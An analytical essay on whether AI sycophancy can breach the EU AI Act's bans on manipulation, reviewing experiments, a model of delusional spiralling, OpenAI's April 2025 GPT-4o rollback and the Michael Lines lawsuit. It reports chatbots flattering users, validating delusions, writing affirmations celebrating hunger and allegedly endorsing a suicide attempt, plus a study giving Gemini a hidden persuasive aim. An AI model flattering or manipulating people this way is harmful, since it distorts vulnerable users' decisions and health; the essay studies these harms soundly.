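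The averages also don't show how the effect is spread across participants. A fall of 0.49 points could mean that everyone became slightly less willing to make up, or that one person in eight dropped by four points and the rest didn't change. The second pattern would look much more like material distortion, although only for a minority.

### Political opinions and self-image

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found similar effects on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with an ordinary version, one with a version told to validate their views and one with a version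 told to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and added GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the ordinary models had no effect on attitudes. A company accused of manipulation over its standard product would cite that result in its defence.

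The European Commission counts forming opinions and beliefs as part of decision-making, so evidence of firmer views on gun control is relevant. But a firmer view is not itself a decision, and an authority would still have to connect it to something the person did. The finding about self-image is easier to connect to the café, since someone who overrates her abilities may well take a bigger risk.

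The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same holds for business plans, calling the café plan "investor-ready" may have done less damage than leaving out the rent. That would favour treating sycophancy as deception, because an authority could focus on what the assistant left out and wouldn't need to prove that compliments are hard to resist.

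### Choices with money at stake

The strongest evidence against material distortion comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists at Carnegie Mellon University. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of 30. For example, participants divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, or decided how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Most decisions paid real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either straight away or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one told to be more sycophantic.

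The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher answer and those who leaned towards a lower one ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices spread). The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. It also made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. Most likely, people learned something useful from the chatbot, and this outweighed the flattery.

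The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the benefit almost disappeared, with its users choosing much as people did without any chat. Neither chatbot distorted choices compared with no AI, but the extra sycophancy pushed the two groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than they would have been with the ordinary chatbot.

A company would rely on the first comparison and an authority on the second. If the right comparison is an assistant without the technique, the experiment shows that sycophancy changes decisions slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version with the sycophancy removed, so the experiment does not show how an ordinary assistant compares with an honest one.

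It is doubtful whether the result carries over to the café. The participants had little at stake and no reason to care about most of the tasks. They had also read a full description of each problem and answered questions to show they understood it, whereas the café owner's plan left out a major cost. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that the tasks are standard ones in economics, and that 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned. That is a good reason to distrust experts' intuitions about sycophancy, including in cases like the café, but it does not show that people who cherish a plan react in the same way as people estimating a stranger's tax bill.

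AI can change people's choices when someone gives it a goal. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's model Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, such as getting people to put more of a hypothetical sum into a risky fund. They instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, but not the other. A control group read cards that also favoured one option. In the finance studies, both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did, and led more people to stake a small bonus on their choice.

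The health studies, on food supplements, had mixed results. The version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. In the policy studies, the instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not make the model more effective.

The studies by Akbulut and colleagues are weak evidence about sycophancy. They counted tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, but not flattery, and the model's task was to get people to do something. Their measure of success also includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. The studies are more useful as a warning that findings from one country may not hold in another. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The experiments by Cheng, Rathje, Ibrahim and Conlon all used American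 participants, so an EU authority has little direct evidence about its own average citizen.

### Weeks of use

A short chat may not show how months of agreement affect someone. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest experiment specifically on sycophancy. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans had either twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none. The conversations were about personal topics that involved possibly unwise behavior, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend.

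Sycophancy had an effect on some measures. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI rather than to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), and more of them said they intended to act on the AI's advice. But they spent as much time with other people as before. They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group and no less humble about them, and they did not rate themselves further above the average person. This last result is hard to reconcile with the one from Rathje's team, although Rathje's chatbots discussed politics.

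Effects this small would not normally count as substantially reducing someone's ability to decide. However, the researchers cleared the chat history after each conversation, so the AI could not use what it had learned about a user earlier, as many commercial assistants do. Another of their experiments, with 592 people, is more relevant to the café. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Anyone who skips a conversation with an accountant for that reason loses the best chance of hearing about the rent.

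Another trial lasted four weeks but studied chatbot use more generally. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), Fang and colleagues found that the conditions they assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

### Whether people can resist

The Act also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so how people respond when given a choice is relevant. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled AIs, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

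People can prefer flattery and still ignore it when they decide what to do. There may also be a limit to how much of it they want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was already fairly sycophantic, so this result is compatible with a preference for some flattery.

It is more worrying that people don't recognise flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw validating chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Cheng's experiments, people often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", and it had more influence on those who thought it objective. People who mistake agreement for an independent opinion don't understand how the system may affect them, and the European Commission expects that understanding as part of an informed decision.

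Telling people that they are reading AI output doesn't solve this. In Cheng's second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the flattery influenced them just as much. The label didn't mention that the writer tended to take their side, and a specific warning about sycophancy might work better.

### A model of delusional spiralling

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, which is one reason to use mathematics. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly logical user who talks to a bot. The flu vaccine is safe, but she is unsure whether it is. In each round she says that it is safe or that it is dangerous, and the more strongly she believes a claim, the more likely she is to make it. The bot then gives her one piece of evidence. With probability π, it picks the evidence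 that will most strengthen her belief in what she just said, and otherwise it is impartial. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence, but she wrongly assumes that the bot is always impartial. A delusional spiral is a run of rounds in which her belief that the vaccine is dangerous keeps growing.

For example, suppose the bot always flatters (π = 1) and each reply doubles the odds she gives to whatever she has just said. She starts out 20% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. If she says it is dangerous four times in a row, the odds rise to 1 to 2, 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and then 4 to 1, which makes her 80% sure. Each reply also makes her more likely to raise the same worry again.

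Most users who start out 20% sure of the falsehood do not come to believe it, because they more often say that the vaccine is safe, and the bot then strengthens that belief instead. In the long run, about 4% of these users become virtually certain of the falsehood, compared with about 20% of those who start out one-third sure. An impartial bot with informative evidence would eventually lead nearly everyone to the truth.

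The model shows that a spiral can happen even when the user is neither gullible nor irrational. This weakens the defence that only unreasonable people could take a chatbot so seriously. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* goes too far in saying that an ideal Bayesian should by definition be immune to manipulation. Perfect logic does not protect a person who is wrong about where her evidence comes from. If she knew that the bot always flattered, she would learn nothing from its replies and her belief would not change. The full model also includes an informed user, who knows the bot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is.

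A model cannot show how often spirals happen or whether real people reason like this. The user in the example has no doctor, friend or newspaper to correct her, and she never has to act on her belief. Models with other assumptions behave differently. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a model that includes the user's love of flattery and the quality of outside sources. In that model, opinion can settle in either a delusional or a healthy state.

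There is little evidence from real people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule while receiving feedback that tended to confirm their guesses, feedback that tended to refute them, or feedback from an unmodified GPT model. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research on this kind of task as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, but a puzzle is very different from a delusion. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, reports a finding by Moore and colleagues that users kept talking for longer when chatbots endorsed their delusions. The endorsement may have prolonged the conversations, or it may be more common in long ones.

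In the model's example, the average user who starts at 20% ends up closer to the truth, but a few end up badly wrong. A legal test based on the average person would miss the harm to those few, so an authority would need to rely on the exception for personalised influence or vulnerable groups.

### An experiment that would satisfy a regulator

The ban requires significant harm, and as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot deliberately cause real harm in an experiment. But a provider could randomly give some of its existing users a less sycophantic version and leave the others with the current one, so that nobody would get more flattery than before. The two versions should be equally knowledgeable and warm, so that only the sycophancy differs. The FIGS tests, which included a system prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth, suggest that this is possible.

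The participants should live in the EU and face a real decision, such as whether to start a business. Before the participants use the assistant, the researchers would record what each one plans to do and how sure they are. Afterwards, the researchers would check whether the participants know the main risks, which tests whether the decision was informed. Six months later, they would find out who had signed a lease, who had asked anyone else for advice and how much each person had spent. Adding a group with no assistant would be sensible, in case a court prefers that comparison.

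Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people with the less sycophantic version put their savings into a weak plan, compared with 13% of those with the current one. The researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the figures were 1% and 1.3%, they would need about 20,000 in each group. A study of that size would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

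An authority would still have to decide whether three extra people in every hundred is a substantial effect. The average effect per user is small, but those three people may have lost everything they had. A sensible authority would weigh how many people were affected and how easily the provider could have prevented the losses.

Even a perfect experiment could not show what a particular person would have done without the flattery. If 13% of users invest with the current version and 10% would have invested anyway, the flattery made the difference for three investors in thirteen, or about 23%, assuming it never put anyone off investing. This could support a finding that the system is likely to distort behaviour, but it would not show that the assistant probably caused any particular investor's loss.

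## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI gave a small number of users a new version of ChatGPT and compared their reactions with those of other users. The trial resembled the experiment described above, except that it measured whether people liked the answers and came back, not what they went on to do. The new version did well, so OpenAI released it to everyone. It flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

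OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so outsiders know unusually well what the company knew and when. This matters because an AI Act case about unintended manipulation depends heavily on what the provider could have foreseen and what it did to prevent the manipulation.

### What the update changed

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year, each time testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the April update was an attempt to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data.

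Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse.

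This can happen even when every signal is useful by itself. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but three points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.6 points higher overall (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3). If it has 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

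OpenAI published its first, much shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback", which had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

### Warnings before the release

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding generally gave good results. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

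Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that people in the user trial preferred the answers of the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A sycophantic model would produce the same results, since many people prefer a sycophantic AI, as Ibrahim and colleagues later found. Preferences and return visits therefore can't show whether a model gives better answers or more flattering ones.

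OpenAI also had experienced staff try the model, and here the two accounts differ. According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

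Both accounts could be true if the team never raised the matter formally. The difference still matters in law, because a discussion of sycophancy by name among the company's own specialists is a stronger warning than vague unease about tone. An authority could settle the point by asking for the messages. Georgetown Law has published a list of questions for such inquiries, including who authorised a release and whether the company had tested how sycophancy affects user retention.

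OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts. A week later, it described this decision as "the wrong call".

### What users saw

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

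By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The EU's ban on manipulative techniques was already in force, although member states had until August to name the authorities that would enforce it. In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says providers should not release general-purpose systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. It expects them to take "effective and verifiable measures" before release if the behaviour is reasonably foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate. Its example is a general-purpose chatbot that may manipulate or deceive people, and its suggested measures include safe design, technical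 safeguards and user control.

Under paragraph 94, an authority should ask whether, by an objective standard, the provider could reasonably have foreseen significant harm, and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent or reduce it. Under paragraph 95, those steps include telling users about the system's limitations, complying with other relevant laws and following good industry practice. Paragraph 96 excuses harm from outside causes that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider knows nothing about.

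Sycophancy was easy to foresee. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Sharma and colleagues had published their tests of commercial assistants in 2023. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, so testing was feasible. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that OpenAI did not know its model was not following the company's goals because it had not run the right tests.

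Serious harm was harder to foresee, although there had been signs of it. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who thought that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. That month, researchers from OpenAI and MIT published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a result of such problems as well as a cause. Some employees also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that colleagues had thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Neither sign proved that flattery was dangerous, but together they were a good reason to look closely at an update that made people come back more often.

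Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that on 15 April, ten days before the update, OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before releasing a model. This probably made little difference to the update, since a test for mass manipulation might not have detected excessive praise for one person's business idea.

OpenAI's precautions against sycophancy fell short of what paragraph 40 describes. Only a few specialists noticed the problem, and OpenAI overrode their judgment because of a good result in the user trial. These shortcomings do not by themselves breach the ban, which has other conditions, but they would make it difficult for OpenAI to use the Commission's exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, which depends on appropriate precautions. Whether releasing a model despite such warnings amounts to intent is a separate question.

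### The defence

OpenAI has a good defence for the update itself. The sycophantic version was available for less than a week, and the company acted within three days of the full release without waiting for a regulator. Krook was mainly concerned with chatbot harm that builds up over months or years.

The harm is also hard to show. The best-known examples came from a user who was joking and a user who was pretending, so neither was deceived. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but did not link them to the April update. A commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before the update, but argues that the update made things much worse.

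An authority could respond that it only has to show that significant harm was reasonably likely. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so serious harm to one in a million would have meant 500 people. The person with the eating disorder was fictional, but a real user who was starving herself might well have received the same reply.

However, the European Commission treats the number of people affected as only one factor and always requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant. Irritation with a chatbot is not significant harm, even if half a billion people feel it. The authority would need evidence that a few days of heavier flattery were likely to lead to serious loss or injury for some users, and the experiments so far provide little. A case confined to those few days would probably fail. Even if it succeeded, the quick withdrawal ought to reduce the fine.

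### GPT-4o after the rollback

OpenAI's position weakened after the rollback. It had told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update known as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

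GPT-4o remained the default until August, with an adjusted system prompt. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that changing a system prompt has less effect than further training. The adjustment was still a reasonable emergency measure, since Pulipaka and colleagues got large improvements from system prompts in other models.

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that sycophantic behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". If the same behaviour appeared a month later, the company could not claim to be surprised, and it would be hard to call the behaviour incidental.

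The excuse in paragraph 96 also became less useful. It protects a provider when a user's troubles lie outside the conversation and the provider does not know about them, but many people tell the assistant about their troubles. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some will be in a fragile state, even if it cannot foresee which ones. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its safety researchers had suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the company did not act on the idea until months later.

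The GPT-5 card also includes GPT-4o's result on OpenAI's sycophancy score, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials with real users, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after they protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). The company had just measured how much more sycophantic GPT-4o was than GPT-5. It can argue that the Commission recommends user control as a safeguard, and that these adults deliberately chose the older model. But OpenAI says they liked its warmth and conversational style, and someone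 who chooses a warm assistant has not necessarily agreed to false praise. Their choice would have been better informed if the menu had shown the difference in sycophancy, which OpenAI had published in a technical document that few customers read.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had become warmer and more customisable. It did not give sycophancy as a reason. Fortune reported that some users were angry again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers can still build products on GPT-4o. After the publicity about GPT-4o's sycophancy, a firm that does so under its own brand would struggle to argue that the sycophancy was unforeseeable.

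### Adequate precaution today

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials go well. Other large providers would now find it hard to argue that such testing is impractical. Paragraph 95 refers to the state of the art, so the precautions expected of a provider increase as testing improves.

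The GPT-5 card was an advance because it gave figures that outsiders could compare. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training, so the model was rewarded for satisfying the grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that less blatant sycophancy is a short-term improvement, but warns that this approach may eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. The measurements on real conversations partly answer this objection. A test not used in training would answer it better, particularly if someone outside the company ran it. The card's section on sycophancy also doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would have held GPT-5 back.

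Later system cards focus on related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that responses falling short of its standards had decreased by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, describes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A model can pass all three tests and still praise a café business plan that omits rent, and the card's table of contents lists no test for sycophancy.

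The August card also describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in its trials with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This decision was easier to defend than the earlier one, because OpenAI had designed the simulations to be unusually difficult and had used the user trials to look for harmful replies rather than popular ones. Still, the tripled failure rate is a clear warning, and if the user trials missed harmful replies, OpenAI will not be able to say that the harm was unforeseeable.

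Providers can also measure sycophancy in ordinary use. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A provider with figures like these knows where to concentrate its precautions, and a regulator can ask whether it did so.

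To take adequate precautions with a product as widely used as ChatGPT, the company should now test every update, however small, for sycophancy in long conversations as well as single replies. It should decide beforehand what result would stop the release and give someone the authority to stop it. It should also know how sycophantic the previous version is, in case it has to restore that version. OpenAI treated the April update as too minor to announce, and the version it restored had much the same fault.

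### Harmful manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice that sets out how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), dates from July 2025, less than three months after the rollback. According to the research centre CSET, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

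The Code's definition of harmful manipulation suits propaganda better than flattery. It refers to "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A sycophantic assistant reaches a large population, but it isn't carrying out a strategy to influence it, and it tells each person something different. The definition also emphasises influence over several turns of conversation that people cannot reasonably detect, which is closer to sycophancy. CADE reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios, so companies still have some room to decide whether to include sycophancy.

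Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four, and one example in the Code is risk to public mental health. Sycophancy seems to fit more naturally here. A company could object that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, whereas Yang and colleagues found plenty of sycophancy in small models. This objection has some force, but an advanced model may flatter more persuasively, and under the Code the number of users can make a risk worse.

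This argument does not arise under the Code's rules on serious incidents, because they depend on what happened to people. A signatory must normally report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to trigger this duty. Signatories must also look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, and make it easier for users to report them. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet checking conversations for signs of distress, so for a company in its position, the duty to look for incidents would probably have mattered more than the deadlines.

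## Children and users in mental health crisis

The AI Act's second ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, a disability or "a specific social or economic situation". As under the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

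In some ways the second ban fits sycophancy better. It doesn't mention techniques, so an authority would not have to show that flattery is purposefully manipulative or deceptive, which was doubtful in the café case. The European Commission adds in paragraph 113 of its Guidelines that the authority need not show that the system impaired people's ability to make informed decisions, since the people concerned are already less able to make them. But the authority must show that the system exploited the vulnerability, which is hard to do when an assistant flatters everybody.

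### The three protected groups

The European Commission defines vulnerability broadly, as any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that can affect a person's decisions or behaviour. The ban is narrower, because the susceptibility must come from belonging to a group defined by age, disability, or social or economic situation. The age group includes older people whose cognitive capacities have declined and everyone under 18, partly because children easily form attachments to AI systems and have trouble judging what is real. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, keeps a person from taking a full part in society. The social and economic group includes, for example, people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and can include people in temporary situations such as unemployment or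 heavy debt.

The word "long-term" may exclude some people in crisis. Someone with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia probably has a disability in this sense, but someone who becomes psychotic for the first time after a month of bad sleep may not, although she may be in just as much danger.

Loneliness is outside the second ban, because anyone can be lonely (paragraph 109). If a 45-year-old has talked to an assistant every night since his divorce, only the first ban could protect him, and an authority would again have to prove a manipulative or deceptive technique. One of the European Commission's examples under the first ban is a companion app whose human-like manner and emotional cues make users dependent on it, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. In paragraph 134, the Commission describes another companion app that also keeps users engaged by seeming human but is unlikely to cause serious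 harm or unhealthy dependency. The two apps could have almost the same design, so a provider can't know which one it has built without checking how its users are doing.

### Making use of a weakness or failing to notice it

In paragraph 103, the European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability in a harmful way. The word "objectively" suggests that intent is not required, but making use of a weakness still differs from overlooking it. For example, a salesman makes use of a man's confusion if he sells him the same kettle three times, but not if he sells him one kettle without noticing the confusion, even if the man later burns himself.

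In the European Commission's examples, an app that is inaccessible to people with disabilities does not exploit them, because it doesn't target their impairments. A system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them either. But under paragraph 110, the provider does exploit them if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to harm them seriously, and doesn't correct it. The same reasoning plausibly implies that a provider exploits people with delusions if it knows its assistant encourages those delusions and doesn't fix it. This is uncertain, because discrimination is often unlawful in itself, while agreeing with people is not.

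An authority could test whether an assistant makes use of a user's vulnerability by replaying the user's messages twice, once with the stored diagnosis or age and once without. If the answers became more affirming when the profile mentioned bipolar disorder, the system would be making use of the disorder. If the answers did not change, the provider could rely on paragraph 125, under which the first ban takes precedence when the exploitation works regardless of a person's vulnerability.

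An authority could reply that the same habit of agreement affects people differently. If an assistant tells a healthy man that he may have a divine calling, he will probably laugh. The reply is dangerous mainly to someone whose illness makes it believable, so its effect arguably depends on the illness even if the model has no record of it. Taken to its limit, though, this argument would make almost any harm to a disabled user count as exploitation, which the example of the inaccessible app seems to rule out. The authority's case is stronger when the person has disclosed the vulnerability and the assistant's later replies build on it.

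The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), can apply to an assistant even if nobody sells it as a therapist. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, points out that the ban refers to a system's objective or effect and not to its intended purpose, so it can cover general-purpose assistants that people use for emotional support. The site considers sycophancy a particular danger in that use. It also argues that the Guidelines bind the Commission unless it can justify departing from them, which would limit the AI Office's freedom to use a narrower definition of exploitation in a case against a large provider.

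### When harm is significant

Both bans set the same threshold, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the European Commission notes that one kind often leads to another, as when distress causes insomnia and then illness. The Commission's first example of physical harm is a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count.

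Under paragraph 92, an authority should consider the person's existing state, the cumulative effect of several actions, and the scale and intensity of the harm, in addition to factors such as severity and permanence, which made the café owner's loss significant.

Psychological harm is the hardest kind to measure because it can build up unnoticed. One message telling a teenager that his family doesn't understand him would hardly be significant, but two hundred over a winter might be if he stopped talking to his parents and became depressed. An authority can consider the messages together. The European Commission recommends a precautionary approach for children and the other protected groups when the evidence is uncertain and the potential harm is serious.

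The second ban requires the same causal link as the first, but the link starts from the exploitation instead of a technique. In paragraph 94, the European Commission ties this link to whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. Lawyers usually treat causation and carelessness as separate questions, because a company's carelessness doesn't make its product any more likely to have caused a particular injury. Combining them makes more sense for a ban meant to prevent harm, since an authority is often judging a risk before any harm has occurred.

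The European Commission's example of a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users into excessive exercise shows that proving a breach may require little evidence about individuals, since nobody in the example has had a heart attack. Although the chatbot "exploits individual vulnerabilities", the Commission puts the example under the first ban, presumably because the chatbot's users need not be children or have a disability.

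### Michael Lines

Two American lawsuits over GPT-4o are detailed enough to apply these tests to real conversations. The AI Act doesn't apply to events in California, but the most serious conversations took place in March and April 2025, soon after the bans took effect in Europe, where people were using the same model. Those conversations also came before the update of late April, so OpenAI can't use its quick withdrawal of that update as a defence. Unless otherwise stated, the details below are the plaintiffs' allegations.

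Michael Lines is a 34-year-old man with bipolar disorder. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), at first he used ChatGPT occasionally, for things like meal plans and powerlifting. In autumn 2024 he told it about his diagnosis and medication. On 10 February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, and the plane had to divert.

On 1 March, Lines wrote that he believed he was the "son of man" but couldn't really bring himself to believe it, and that he felt lost and alone. GPT-4o suggested that this might be a "spiritual calling". When he said he worried he was in "a crazy delusion", it replied that doubt was "part of the journey". Over the next three weeks, it told him that he wasn't crazy, began to write as Jesus and promised to appear to him in person. At the end of March, he attempted suicide. Lines alleges that GPT-4o's replies that day endorsed his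 decision instead of directing him to emergency help. He spent almost two weeks in hospital.

*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the user's complaint as reportedly the first to focus on OpenAI's impact on disabled people. The complaint makes two accusations. The first, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fueled delusions*, is that ChatGPT made his disorder worse through "a lack of safeguards for users with mental illness", which would be a failure to react. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law go further and say that the system stored what he had disclosed about his diagnosis and medication and used it to create greater intimacy, which, if true, means the system made use of his disability.

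The evidence for the more serious accusation is mixed. ChatGPT's memory was switched on, and some replies drew on personal details, including one in April that invoked his late mother. But the most damaging replies quoted in the complaint respond to what he had been writing about God and don't mention his diagnosis. A model with no information about his health could have written them. An authority would need the stored profile, and probably the replay test, to find out whether the diagnosis affected the replies.

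Lines had a manic episode on the plane before the exchanges about being the son of man, and he raised that idea himself, so GPT-4o's agreement did not create his belief. Mania can also get worse without a chatbot. The agreement is more likely to have removed his doubts, which he expressed at least three times in March. He had been seeing medical professionals regularly, so he could plausibly have called one if the assistant had taken his worry about a delusion seriously. The evidence of causation is stronger here than in the café owner's case, because she never told the assistant that she thought her plan might be a mistake.

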